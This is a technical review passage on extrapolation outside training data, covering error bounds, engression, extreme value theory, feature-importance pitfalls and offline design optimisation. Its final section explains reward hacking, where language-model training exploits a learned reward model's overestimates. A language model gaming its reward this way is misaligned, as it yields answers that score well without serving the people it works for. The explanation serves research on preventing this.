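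Pretraining can introduce such an assumption without the user choosing it. When Aguilar and colleagues gave TimesFM values of the polynomial, it continued them roughly as a sine. Its error was 9.5% against the sine and 99.8% against the polynomial.

A slightly wrong assumption can be hard to detect from the fit inside the training range. In a related test on periodic functions of several inputs, the researchers set the assumed frequency 10% too low. Outside the training range, the root-mean-square error was 0.258, compared with 0.008 for the correct frequency and 0.554 for raw inputs. Inside the range, the wrong frequency had the lower error, 0.004 against 0.008, so choosing by fit there would have selected it.

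A model can predict badly outside its training range even when it has the right inputs. By Kepler's third law, the logarithm of a planet's orbital period is linear in the logarithms of its distance from the star and the star's mass. Aguilar and colleagues fitted a linear regression and a neural network to these logarithms for 1,881 exoplanets within half the Earth–Sun distance of their stars, then tested both models on 481 planets farther out. Their errors were almost equal inside the training range, at 4.2% and 4.4%, but outside it the regression had an error of 3.8% and the network 60.9%. The regression could only extrapolate linearly, as the law requires, while the network had no such constraint.

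### Bounds that grow with the distance between distributions

Machine-learning theory does contain guarantees for distribution shift. Most of them bound the error in use by the error on the training distribution plus a distance between the two distributions, and a simple version takes only a few lines to prove. Let $e(x) = |f(x) - \hat f(x)|$ be the error of the model $\hat f$ at input $x$, and suppose that $e$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance (a Lipschitz condition). Pair each training input $x$ with a test input $x'$. Then $e(x') \le e(x) + L\lVert x - x'\rVert$. Averaging over the pairing with the shortest average distance gives

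$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\, e \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\, e + L\, W_1(\text{train}, \text{test}).$$

The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is the shortest average distance the training inputs have to move to match the test distribution.

*Into the Danger Zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) shows how quickly such bounds become uninformative. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly over a $d$-dimensional unit cube and the test inputs over a cube with sides of $1 + \delta$. Stretching every coordinate by $1+\delta$ turns the first distribution into the second and moves a point $x$ by $\delta\lVert x\rVert$. The typical length of $x$ is about $\sqrt{d/3}$, so the distance between the distributions is of order $\delta\sqrt d$. With ten inputs and sides 50% longer, it is about 0.9. If $L$ is 1 and the outputs lie between 0 and 1, the bound allows an average error almost as large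 as the whole output range. More training data can't reduce the part of the bound that comes from this distance, because it shrinks only the first term.

The bound is loose for many functions, but a Lipschitz condition alone doesn't support a much better one. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, define extrapolation uncertainty as the largest possible difference, at distance $\delta$ from the data, between two functions that agree on the data. For functions with Lipschitz constant $L$, it is $2L\delta$, because one function can rise at the maximum rate while the other falls at the same rate. The uncertainty is zero for linear functions and infinite for functions known only to be increasing.

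Assumptions about derivatives lie in between. Engelke and colleagues describe a method by Pfister and Bühlmann, which assumes that a chosen derivative stays within the limits it had inside the training range. For $x^2$ between −3 and 3, the second derivative is always 2, and assuming that it stays there gives the correct value of 36 at $x = 6$. The first derivative ranges from −6 to 6, and assuming that it stays within those limits gives a band from −9 to 27, which doesn't contain the true value. The width of such a band therefore measures the uncertainty that remains if the assumption holds, and doesn't include the chance that the assumption is wrong.

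Hay and Sharon (2024), in *Function Extrapolation with Neural Networks and Its Application for Manifolds*, prove that if the target is a weighted sum of a finite set of known functions, the extrapolation error is at most the error on the data times a condition number. The condition number depends on the chosen functions and on the two regions. The Chebyshev factors for polynomials are multipliers of this kind. The advantage of a multiplier over an added distance is that the error outside the range goes to zero when the error on the data does.

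### A guarantee for very smooth functions

Adcock and colleagues use a multiplier to prove that large shifts can be harmless for a particular class of holomorphic functions. Holomorphic functions extend to complex inputs and are differentiable there too, which is a much stronger condition than ordinary smoothness. The values of such a function on any interval determine it everywhere it extends to, which rules out the addition of $e^{-1/(x-3)}$ above. The sine and its Taylor polynomial are both holomorphic, so exact data would distinguish them. Prediction can still be unstable, because small errors in the data can grow enormously.

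Take one input with training range −1 to 1 and the function $1/(x+3)$, which breaks down at $x = -3$. The key quantity is

$$\zeta(\omega) = \omega + \sqrt{\omega^2 - 1}.$$

Inside the range, the error of a good polynomial approximation of degree $n$ shrinks like $\zeta(3)^{-n}$, or $5.83^{-n}$. Between the edge and $\omega = 2$, an error in the polynomial can grow by a factor of roughly $\zeta(2)^n$, or $3.73^n$. The approximation error at 2 therefore shrinks like $0.64^n$, so a polynomial fitted to exact data can reach any accuracy there. Errors in the data, however, still grow like $3.73^n$, and they stay under control only if the degree rises no faster than the logarithm of the sample size. The error then falls like a power of the sample size rather than exponentially.

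With many inputs, the training region is the box where each input lies between −1 and 1, and the test inputs may follow any distribution on a wider box where input $i$ lies between $-\omega_i$ and $\omega_i$. The result allows infinitely many inputs. For functions of the kind Adcock and colleagues use in their experiments, whose first singularity in input $i$ lies a distance $\delta_i$ beyond the edge of its range, their extrapolation condition reduces to

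$$\sum_i \frac{\zeta(\omega_i)^{2/p - 1} - 1}{\delta_i} < 1$$

for some $p$ between 0 and 1. Each input that the user widens uses up part of a fixed budget. An input with a distant singularity uses little of it, and an input that stays in its training range uses none, because $\zeta(1) = 1$.

If the condition holds, then with high probability the largest error anywhere in the wider box is at most a constant times

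$$C\left(\frac{m}{\log^4 m}\right)^{-(1/p - 1)} + \frac{\lVert e\rVert_2}{\log^2 m},$$

where $m$ is the number of training examples and $e$ lists the errors in their outputs. A smaller $p$ gives a faster rate but a stricter condition. With $p = 2/3$ the first term falls roughly like $m^{-1/2}$, and widening an input by 10% costs $1.43/\delta_i$. With $p = 1/2$ it falls roughly like $1/m$ and the same widening costs $2.78/\delta_i$.

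The noise term $\lVert e\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of squared errors, not of their average, so measurement noise of a fixed size makes it grow like $\sqrt m$, and the bound gets worse as data accumulate. The guarantee therefore suits simulators, whose outputs have tiny errors, much better than field instruments. Adcock and colleagues leave ordinary statistical noise to future work.

The output of many physical models depends strongly on a few inputs and very smoothly on the rest. If the inputs are numbered so that the smoother ones come later, the later ones have more distant singularities. Widening their ranges therefore loses less accuracy, so the widening factor $\omega_i$ can grow with $i$. Adcock and colleagues work out the case where $b_i$, a measure of roughness proportional to $1/\delta_i$, falls like $i^{-a}$ and $\omega_i = i^b$. If the roughness is small enough overall,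 then with $a = 3$ and $b = 1/2$ the hundredth input can range ten times as far as in training, and the error still falls almost like $m^{-0.75}$, compared with almost $m^{-2}$ inside the original box.

The name "blessing of high dimensionality" is slightly flattering, because extra inputs don't make a given function easier to extrapolate. With one input, a stable method loses its exponential convergence rate outside the range, whereas with very many inputs the rate is only a power of $m$ even inside the range, and widening every input's range moderately by the same factor preserves that power.

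The theorem's estimators are also somewhat impractical. The polynomial version would search through an enormous collection of candidate polynomials. The network version uses tanh networks that are built to approximate those polynomials and whose hidden weights can take only certain discrete values. Such a network still levels off eventually, but only outside the box that the theorem covers. In both versions, the designer needs to know the wider box before training.

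### Experiments on wings, circuits and fluids

Adcock and colleagues ran their experiments with ordinary estimators that had no information about the test box. For a product of 32 fractions like $1/(x+3)$, with $\delta_i = 2i^2$, the theory predicts that the error of a polynomial fit falls like $m^{-0.41}$ when every input is 10% beyond its range, like $m^{-0.15}$ at 20%, and does not converge from about 34%. The measured errors fell faster than predicted, and were still falling at 60% and 80%. The theory's condition for convergence is therefore sufficient but apparently far from necessary, at least for this function.

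The wing-weight function is a standard test formula with ten inputs. When the inputs are rescaled to the range −1 to 1, nine have their nearest singularities at distances between 2.10 and 9 from the centre, and the tenth has none. The researchers trained networks with 15 hidden layers of 150 tanh units on between 10 and 1,280 examples, and tested them on boxes that extended a fraction $\theta$ of the way to these limits (with a limit of 10 for the tenth input). In every box the error fell as a power of the sample size, though at different rates. The squared error was well below the Wasserstein distance that enters the standard bound. For these boxes that distance, in its root-mean-square form, is about $9.1\,\theta$. Going a tenth of the way to the limits therefore contributes 0.91 to the bound before any Lipschitz constant is applied, regardless of the number of training examples.

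They give exact rates for two other formulas from the same library. For an electrical circuit with six inputs, the error fell like $m^{-0.40}$ inside the training box, where $m$ is the number of training examples, and like $m^{-0.19}$ when each input ranged 30% farther. For a piston with seven inputs, it fell like $m^{-0.44}$ inside the box and like $m^{-0.21}$ when each input ranged 40% farther. Halving the circuit error therefore takes about 6 times as many examples inside the box and about 38 times as many in the wider one.

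In the Navier–Stokes experiment, a network learned an operator, which maps one function to another. It received the initial swirl (vorticity) of a two-dimensional fluid and predicted how it would evolve. The researchers trained it on between 150 and 4,800 simulated flows with smooth starting fields, then tested it on rougher ones. A parameter $\alpha$ controls the smoothness and was 2.5 in training. Lowering it to 1.5 would multiply the variance of a wave that repeats once across the domain by about 96, and that of a wave that repeats twelve times by about 5,700. For every $\alpha$ they tested, the error fell as a power of the number of training flows, but more slowly for $\alpha$ closer to 1. Again, the squared errors were far smaller than the Wasserstein distances.

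These results are good evidence that the standard bounds are too pessimistic for smooth physical formulas. They are weaker evidence that the theorem explains the results, since the networks differ from the ones it covers and the fluid experiment uses normally distributed inputs, which the theorem excludes. In the wing, circuit and piston tests, the researchers also knew where each formula breaks down and kept the test boxes inside those limits, but a user with an unknown function doesn't know its limits. The function for the idealised carbon monoxide sensor has a sharp corner at 15 ppm, so it is not holomorphic on any interval containing that point.

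### Noise added before the curve

Shen and Meinshausen exploit a source of information that ordinary regression throws away. The usual model is $Y = g(X) + \eta$, with the noise $\eta$ added to the output. In a pre-additive model the noise enters first:

$$Y = g(X + \eta).$$

This could happen if the recorded input differs randomly from the input that drives the process. An observation at the edge of the range can then carry information about the curve beyond it.

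Suppose that $g(x) = x^2$, the recorded inputs run from 1 to 3, and the noise added to the input before applying $g$ lies between −1 and 1 with a median of zero. The median output at $x = 3$ is 9. The largest output at $x = 2$ is also 9, so the largest noise must be 1. The largest output at $x = 3$ is 16, and the same noise must have produced it, so $g(4) = 16$, even though the recorded inputs stop at 3.

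The argument needs $g$ to be increasing (or decreasing), so that the largest noise gives the most extreme output. It also needs the whole distribution of outputs at each input, which a fit to the mean or median discards. Shen and Meinshausen therefore train a network that takes random noise as an extra input and generates outputs. They minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,|Y - \hat g(X,\epsilon)| - \tfrac12 |\hat g(X,\epsilon) - \hat g(X,\epsilon')|\,\right],$$

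where $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon'$ are independent noise draws. The first term rewards outputs close to the data. The second rewards spread, and the minimum occurs when the generated distribution matches the true one. They call the method engression.

Suppose a model adds noise to the input before applying a function $g$. If $g$ is strictly monotone and twice differentiable, and the noise is unbounded in both directions, the output distributions inside the training range provably determine those at every other input. Under the same conditions, the usual model, which adds noise to the output, has infinite extrapolation uncertainty. Unusually, more input noise helps extrapolation. In practice, extrapolation works only over a limited distance because a finite sample contains few extreme draws. Among 1,000 observations near the edge of the training range with normal noise, the largest draw is typically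 a little over three standard deviations.

In a demonstration on real data, they trained networks to predict one air pollutant from another, using only the lowest quarter of the second pollutant's values. The networks had three to nine layers, with ten random starts for each. Inside the training range, engression and ordinary least squares did about equally well. Outside it, the predictions of the least-squares networks scattered widely, while those of the engression networks followed the data for some distance and then drifted moderately away.

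Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, apply the idea to combinations of inputs that lie within each input's training range but outside the training domain. Each of their training examples has only one active input, as when a laboratory has tested drugs singly and wants to predict the effects of combinations. They prove that these single-input data determine the output distribution for the combinations if the noise is inside the interaction term and further assumptions hold, including monotonicity in the noise. They acknowledge that neither their neural network nor the original engression software enforces all the assumptions in the proofs.

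### Regular tails

Extreme value theory makes an assumption about rare values instead. For a very wide class of distributions, the excess over a high threshold $u$ approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

$$\Pr(X > u + x \mid X > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\gamma x}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\gamma}.$$

The scale $\sigma$ and the shape $\gamma$ are estimated from the observations above $u$, and the formula then gives probabilities for values larger than any in the sample. If 5% of values exceed $u = 100$, with $\sigma = 20$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, then one value in 10,000 exceeds about 347. With $\gamma = 0.3$, that level rises to about 463. Estimates of the shape depend on only the few largest observations, so an error of 0.1 is quite plausible.

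Engelke and colleagues review ways to use this regularity to predict at extreme inputs. Buriticá and Engelke rescale the input and the output so that both follow a Laplace distribution. In many cases the median of the rescaled output is then close to a straight line at large inputs, and they can control the relative error up to a limit that depends on the sample size. A related result for classification shows that the best decision for extreme inputs depends on the input's direction but not its size. A model can learn this decision rule from the largest training inputs and apply it to larger ones.

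These methods apply only to extreme inputs that are rare but come from the same distribution as the training data. A flood larger than any on record may fit that description if the climate and the river stay the same. The methods don't cover a sensor that is moved from an office to a foundry, because the conditions it measures have changed.

### Whether high-dimensional prediction is always extrapolation

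In all these results, extrapolation means predicting outside a range, a box or a distribution's support. Balestriero and colleagues define it as predicting outside the convex hull of the training sample, which is why they conclude that models with more than about 100 inputs almost always extrapolate. Their sample-size formula is a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988 for points spread evenly through a ball. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already made a similar point, because the volume of a high-dimensional shape concentrates near its boundary.

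Images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, but Balestriero and colleagues show that this does not guarantee that new images lie inside the hull of the training data. Even new points on a one-dimensional curve fall outside the hull if the curve bends through many dimensions, because the result depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data. They also examined the 512 internal features of a trained image network. Using 10 randomly chosen features, about 90% of ImageNet test images lay inside the hull of the training images. The share fell to 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30.

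Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometry but rejects the conclusion. The midpoint of a curved arc lies off the straight line between the arc's ends, but it is still between them when position is measured along the arc. He trained a second network to compress and then reconstruct the 128 features in the last hidden layer of image classifiers. Compressing them to eight dimensions, and sometimes to four, preserved the classifier's accuracy, and most test images lay inside the hull in that compressed space. Closeness to training examples also predicted accuracy better than hull membership did.

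Compression can make points outside the hull appear to be inside it. Balestriero and colleagues applied eight popular compression methods to the corners of a high-dimensional cube. No corner lies in the hull of the others, but many appeared to in the resulting two-dimensional pictures. Bonnasse-Gahot's test is more convincing than a picture because the classifier still works on the reconstructed features, but whether a point lies inside the hull still depends on the choice of space. *Over-parameterization* (2022) describes image classification as extrapolation that is significant but limited, even in a space of 64 features.

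The disagreement is mostly about which definition is useful. The theorem of Bárány and Füredi describes where new points lie relative to old ones and doesn't bound a model's error at either.

### Which assumptions a user can check

The most informative check uses observations just past the edge of the training range. At $x = 4$, the sine and its Taylor polynomial differ by 0.095. With noise of 0.1, twelve observations there distinguish them as reliably as about 51,000 between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. If new observations are unavailable, an analyst can hold back the outermost strip of the existing data, fit each candidate to the rest and compare their errors on the strip. Aguilar and colleagues tried this in 300 runs with data from a sine and four candidate sets of inputs. Comparing errors on the strip selected the sine and cosine inputs in every run, while ordinary cross-validation selected them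 in 81.3% of runs and a polynomial in the rest. However, the four candidates included the correct one, which a user can't take for granted.

Some assumptions about behaviour outside the range can be checked against data inside it. Periodicity can be tested if the data cover several periods. Pre-additive noise makes outputs more variable where the curve is steep, so a constant spread around a clearly curved function is evidence against it. A spread that grows with the slope is weaker evidence for pre-additive noise, because output noise that happens to grow with the slope looks much the same. If the tail is generalised Pareto, the estimated shape parameter should stay roughly stable as the threshold rises, although each increase leaves fewer observations to estimate it from.

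Monotonicity, limits on derivatives and distance to the nearest singularity are harder to check, because they matter outside the training range. An analyst can fit polynomials of increasing degree and see how quickly the error falls, which for a holomorphic function indicates how far away its singularities are. For the carbon monoxide sensor, this check would give the most favourable result possible, because a straight line already fits below 15 ppm and higher degrees add only noise. Testing the model on held-back readings between 12 and 15 ppm would probably be just as reassuring, and neither check would reveal the plateau at higher concentrations.

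## Experiments on models fitted to observed data and queried outside it

The simplest controlled experiment on extrapolation trains a model on part of the range and tests it on the rest. The true answers come from a known function, a simulator or the held-back outer part of a record.

### Tests that withhold part of the range

Physical laws often stay accurate far beyond the data that led to them, but neural networks usually don't. *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (Dakhmouche and Gorji, 2025) attributes this difference to how the networks are built. A standard network adds and nests many copies of one curve, such as the sigmoid, whereas a physical law can combine parts that behave quite differently.

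Dakhmouche and Gorji describe this variety with differential equations. Exponential growth satisfies $y' = y$, a sine satisfies $y'' = -y$ and a quadratic satisfies $y''' = 0$. The order of an equation, meaning the order of its highest derivative, limits how its solutions can behave. Oscillation, for example, needs at least a second-order equation. They say a model has "structural variability" if its building blocks satisfy equations of different kinds. They prove that if all the blocks satisfy the same linear equation, some smooth function fits the training data to any accuracy and still lies arbitrarily far from everything the model can represent.

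The large gap in this theorem could lie between two training inputs rather than outside their range, because the proof measures distance over an interval that contains them. Variety also doesn't protect a fitted model against functions that agree with it on all the data but depart from it beyond that range, such as the earlier one with $1000\,e^{-1/(x-3)}$ added.

In the experiment, Dakhmouche and Gorji compared an ordinary network, with three layers of 16 sigmoid units, with a weighted sum of subnetworks of different depths. The different depths give the parts equations of different orders. These are the mean squared errors outside the training range, averaged over several test windows:

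| True function | Ordinary network | Mixed depths |
|---|---|---|
| Sine | 1.172 | 0.082 |
| More complex periodic function | 1.592 | 0.416 |
| Quadratic | 0.218 | 0.149 |
| tanh | 0.0018 | 0.0076 |

On the sine, the ordinary network did worse than a constant prediction of 0, which would have had an error of at most 1 because a sine stays between -1 and 1. Mixing depths cut the error on the sine by 93% and on the quadratic by about a third, but it quadrupled the error on tanh, though that error was still small. This makes sense because tanh levels off as a sigmoid network does, so the ordinary network already had the right form. On electricity readings, the mixed network's error was 23% lower in the shortest of four test windows and only 1% lower in the longest.

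It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from structural variety and how much from having more than one network. A control using a sum of several equally deep subnetworks would have helped separate the two effects. Any advantage on a sine must eventually end, because a sum of sigmoid networks still approaches a constant far from the data.

Kobayashi, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Sensing to Enable Real-Time Monitoring of Inaccessible Locations & Unmeasurable Parameters*, trained a network on 1,236 simulated flows in a compact heat exchanger. The network used the heating along the wall and the temperature and speed of the incoming fluid to predict the pressure and three velocity components at 3,977 points on an internal plane that sensors can't reach. Its average relative error was 0.95% on 310 held-out simulations within the training ranges.

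The researchers then ran 50 more simulations with all three operating conditions about 15% outside their ranges, and tested the network without retraining it. The average error rose to 1.75%. It was 2.17% for the 25 cases below the ranges and 1.34% for the 25 above. The largest error was 3.82%, compared with 1.05% within the ranges.

The test can't identify the cause of this asymmetry because it lowered speed, temperature and heating together. The simulator's results, used here as the true answers, may also be less trustworthy on the low side, because slower fluid is less turbulent and the simulator uses a turbulence model designed for fully turbulent flow.

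Each of the three conditions can be below or above its training range, so there are eight combinations in which all three are out of range. The researchers tested two. An operator might worry more about an untested one, in which the flow slows while the heating rises.

They also tested three other networks on the same 50 cases. The error of one, NOMAD, rose only from 16.4% to 17.6% outside the ranges, while the main network's grew by a factor of 1.8. But NOMAD's error outside the ranges was still ten times the main network's, so a small rise in error can simply mean that a model was poor to begin with.

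The two studies are compatible because a sine changes direction within a short distance, while the flow in the exchanger probably changes gradually over an extra 15%. Kobayashi and colleagues limit their claim to the same geometry, simulator and turbulence model, and don't extend it to larger shifts or to measurements from a real exchanger.

### Synthetic points labelled by a teacher

Someone who has no simulator can still create synthetic inputs and label them with another learned model. Ramlan and colleagues, whose overall result appeared earlier, ran the following procedure:

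1. Rescale each input to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Estimate the density of the training points, with Gaussian bumps of width 0.3, and mark the tenth of them with the lowest density.
3. Pick one of the marked points at random and add normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to each of its inputs.
4. Label the new point with the teacher's prediction.
5. Repeat until there are 200 or 300 synthetic points, about one for every nine real points in the denser region.

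Each student was trained twice, with and without the synthetic points, and its errors were compared on the same test set. A neural network, a random forest and two versions of symbolic regression each served as teacher and as student. Both symbolic versions used the same evolutionary search, but one picked the formula with the lowest training error, while the other picked a simpler formula, at the point where further accuracy would require much more complexity. The 16 pairings were tested on six data sets (Gurson, pollen, red wine, white wine, AF1 and AF2), giving 96 comparisons.

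In the sparse region, 52 comparisons improved, 43 of them significantly at the 5% level. In the dense region, 48 improved. If synthetic points had no effect, about five of the 96 tests would be expected to reach significance by chance, so many of the gains are probably real. But the tests were one-sided and did not assess whether the cases that got worse did so significantly.

Some of the harms were large. The worst change was −408%, for a neural network on AF2 whose teacher was the simpler symbolic model. Its error rose to about five times its original value. (The caption of the main results table swaps teachers and students, which would reverse the roles in this case. The paper's text has them the right way round.)

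Which models made good teachers depended on the data set. On AF1 and AF2, the neural network reduced the other models' errors by between 34% and 53% when it was the teacher, but every other teacher increased its own error, by between 66% and 408%. On both wine data sets, the random forest improved every other kind of student, and every other teacher made it worse. When a random forest taught another random forest, the student's error rose by only 1% to 3% on the five data sets other than Gurson.

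This pattern fits the earlier point that a student gains when its teacher predicts better than the student would alone. An analyst who knew the teacher was better could use it directly, unless they wanted a readable formula. Symbolic students benefited more often than the others, in about two thirds of their pairings.

Ramlan and colleagues suggest training students with and without synthetic data and choosing between them by their results on a validation set from the dense region. They report that students that do well there almost always do well in the sparse region too. This check would have caught the worst case, where error rose even more in the dense region than in the sparse one. It would have failed on the pollen data, where the simpler symbolic teacher reduced a random forest's error by 2% in the dense region but increased it by 55% in the sparse one.

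This paper corrects an earlier workshop version. The researchers revised their interpretation of the extrapolation results, re-evaluated the significance tests and updated the conclusion.

### Explanation methods and impossible inputs

Analysts also send models outside their training domain without meaning to, when they try to explain a model's predictions. Permutation importance, the shuffling method described earlier, is the best-studied example. For a model $f$ and a loss $L$, the importance of input $j$ is

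$$VI_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L\big(y_i, f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big) - L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)\Big],$$

where $x_i^{\pi,j}$ is the $i$-th example after shuffling column $j$. Every shuffled value is within its training range, but the combination may be impossible. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status produces pregnant men.

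The earlier result about ten inputs came from a simulation with the function

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0x_6 + 0.5x_7 + 0.8x_8 + 1.2x_9 + 1.5x_{10} + \text{noise}.$$

The data had 2,000 observations, with each input uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. When the inputs were independent, a random forest, a neural network and a linear regression all ranked them correctly. When Hooker and Mentch gave $x_1$ and $x_2$ a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the neural network ranked both too high, often above $x_9$, which has a larger coefficient.

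The linear regression gave the inputs the correct order of importance. For a least-squares line with coefficient $\beta_j$, the expected importance under squared error is $2\beta_j^2$ times the input's variance, regardless of correlations. With a variance of 1/12, a coefficient of 1 gives an importance of 0.167 and a coefficient of 1.2 gives 0.240. Shuffling did not distort these importances because the linear model extrapolated correctly into the empty corners. The distortion therefore occurs only when the inputs are correlated and the model is flexible.

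A random forest makes systematic errors on shuffled points. In the earlier two-input example, where the output depends only on $x_1$, suppose that shuffling moves a point to (0.9, 0.1). Some trees put this point in a leaf with examples from the top of the diagonal and predict about 0.9, while others put it in a leaf with examples from the bottom and predict about 0.1. If the trees split evenly, the forest predicts 0.5 where the true value is 0.9. The squared error of 0.16 counts towards the importance of $x_2$, even though $x_2$ has no effect on the output.

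Neural networks showed no such consistent bias in the simulations. Their predictions in the corners varied a lot between training runs, and this variation also increased the measured importance.

Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0.8 and varied the sample size from 100 to 5,000. A larger sample removed the distortion when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ still ranked too high.

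Other explanation methods have the same weakness of querying the model on input values that may never occur together. A partial dependence plot sets one input to the same value in every example and averages the predictions, then repeats this for other values. SHAP also combines such values when it divides a prediction among the inputs.

Hooker and Mentch recommend two kinds of remedy. An analyst can draw replacement values for an input from its distribution given the other inputs, which keeps the new points near the data. Or the analyst can remove or shuffle the input, train a new model and compare accuracy. Four measures built from these ideas agreed on the ranking in their simulations. All four require either training another model or estimating how the inputs depend on one another. The subtitle of the journal version, *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and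 Zhou, 2021), states that variable importance "requires at least one more model".

The remedies also change what the score means. In the ten-input example, $x_2$ contains most of the information in $x_1$. If replacement values for $x_1$ are drawn from its distribution given $x_2$, its expected importance in a linear model falls from 0.167 to about 0.034, which is below the 0.042 for $x_7$, even though the coefficient of $x_7$ is half as large. The new score measures what $x_1$ adds once the other inputs are known, so two correlated inputs can both get low scores even if the pair matters a lot. Hooker and Mentch therefore suggest removing such pairs together and retraining.

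Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 inputs. Temperature looked important under the standard shuffling method but quite unimportant when they retrained the model after shuffling. Other inputs probably carry much of the same information, so the retrained model could do without temperature even if temperature affects rentals.

*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* offers three further remedies. The first converts each input to a normal distribution by rank, predicts it from the other inputs, shuffles only the prediction errors and converts the result back. This keeps each input within its training range. If the inputs follow a Gaussian copula, meaning they are jointly normal after the conversion, the new points provably have the same distribution as the originals. The second applies the same conversion to "knockoffs",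 artificial copies of the inputs that preserve their correlations. The third moves an input only between the ends of a small interval around its observed value.

The copula condition matters for the first two methods. For example, if the training points lie on a circle, the average of one coordinate is the same whatever the value of the other. The first method's prediction is then useless, so shuffling the prediction errors is the same as shuffling the input freely, and the new points fill the empty middle of the circle.

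### Searching for the highest predicted score

A search for the highest predicted score favours inputs that the model overrates, as described earlier. A simple case shows how large the effect can be. Let $\hat f(x) = f(x) + e(x)$, where $f$ is the true score and $e$ the prediction error. If scores and errors are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviations $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_e$, the expected true score of a candidate is

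$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid \hat f] = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_f^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,\hat f.$$

Suppose a search compares 2,000 designs whose true scores have a standard deviation of 1. The prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 for the half of the designs that are close to the training data and 1 for the half that are far from it.

| | Highest predicted score | Expected true score of that design |
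|---|---|---|
| 1,000 designs near the data | 3.26 | 3.23 |
| 1,000 designs far from the data | 4.58 | 2.29 |

The search will nearly always choose a distant design. That design's true score will be about half the prediction, and lower than that of the best nearby design. The bias comes from the selection, because the model's errors average zero among both nearby and distant designs.

Searches that follow the model's slope can make this worse, because they aren't limited to a list of random candidates. Gradient ascent repeatedly changes the design in the direction that raises the prediction fastest, whether the rise is real or an error. If the model is a ReLU network that keeps rising in a straight line, the search stops only at a limit the designer has set. *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity* (2025) adds that far from the data, a tiny change in the network's weights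 can change its predictions a lot, so the direction of the search can be partly arbitrary.

Engineers face this problem in offline optimisation, where they look for the best design using only a fixed record of past tests. The record often contains few good designs, so engineers often have to search outside it to find better ones. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, use the term "objective hacking" for the exploitation of a model's errors in these unseen regions.

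Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, argue that accurate scores are the wrong goal. The search only needs the model to rank good designs above bad ones. Their method, distribution-aware ranking, divides the record into the best fifth and the rest. It then trains a network $h$ mostly on pairs with one design from each group, using the loss

$$\max\big(0,\; 0.4 - (h(x_{\text{better}}) - h(x_{\text{worse}}))\big).$$

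The loss is zero once the network's output for the better design is at least 0.4 higher than its output for the other. Because the loss depends only on the difference between outputs, a single output doesn't estimate how well a design will perform.

The first test of the method used the Branin function, a standard test problem with two inputs and three equally good optima. The training data contained only the worst 60% of the sampled designs. A network trained on squared error produced a flattened surface and missed one of the good regions, while the ranking network recovered all three. The ranking network also made the fewest ranking errors at every distance tested, but all three methods in the comparison made more of these errors as the test included designs farther from the data.

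They then used five tasks from Design-Bench, a collection of design problems. The scores run from 0 for the worst design in each task's full data set to 1 for the best:

| Task | Best design in the training data | Best of 128 proposals from the ranking method |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of an ant-like robot | 0.565 | 0.941 |
| Shape of a four-legged robot | 0.884 | 0.959 |
| Superconducting material | 0.400 | 0.506 |
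| DNA sequence of length 8 | 0.439 | 0.988 |
| DNA sequence of length 10 | 0.467 | 0.686 |

The proposals beat the training data on every task, which shows that searching outside the data can find better designs. But the measure is generous because it counts only the best true score among 128 proposals, so the other 127 could fail without lowering the result. That suits a laboratory that can test 128 DNA sequences, but an engineer who can build only one prototype needs to know how good a typical proposal is. The superconductor task has a further weakness. Design-Bench scores new materials with a random forest fitted to known ones, so a method can do well by matching another learned model.

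Lyu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the ranking error. It contains the term

$$L\;\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{dist}(x, \mathcal{M})\big],$$

which is the average distance from near-optimal designs to the training data $\mathcal{M}$, multiplied by a Lipschitz constant. They conclude that no offline method can avoid overoptimistic predictions when the best designs are far from the data. An upper bound can't establish that, because the actual error may be much smaller. The stronger argument is the earlier one that two functions can agree on all the data and differ elsewhere, in which case no method can tell which design is better. Their proof that ranking is better than regression has a similar gap, since it compares two upper bounds and not the errors themselves.

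Many other remedies make the model more pessimistic or more stable away from the data. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) also describes methods that skip the search and train a generative model to produce designs with a requested score. Training a pessimistic model requires defining which inputs count as away from the data, and the definition can be too narrow. *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (2025) makes this criticism of COMs, a well-known method that lowers predictions at the inputs gradient ascent reaches in its first few steps and so may leave overestimates elsewhere uncorrected.

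### Learned reward models

The same selection effect arises in the training of language models. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher. Further training then adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers. If the reward model overrates some unusual kind of answer, this training makes such answers more common. This is usually called "reward hacking", which Kim and colleagues treat as another term for objective hacking. Reward models already learn from rankings, so ranking alone doesn't solve the problem.

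A common safeguard is to penalise the language model for moving away from its original behaviour. Let $p_0(a)$ be the original probability of answer $a$, $r(a)$ its predicted reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. With the usual penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best new probabilities are

$$p(a) \propto p_0(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

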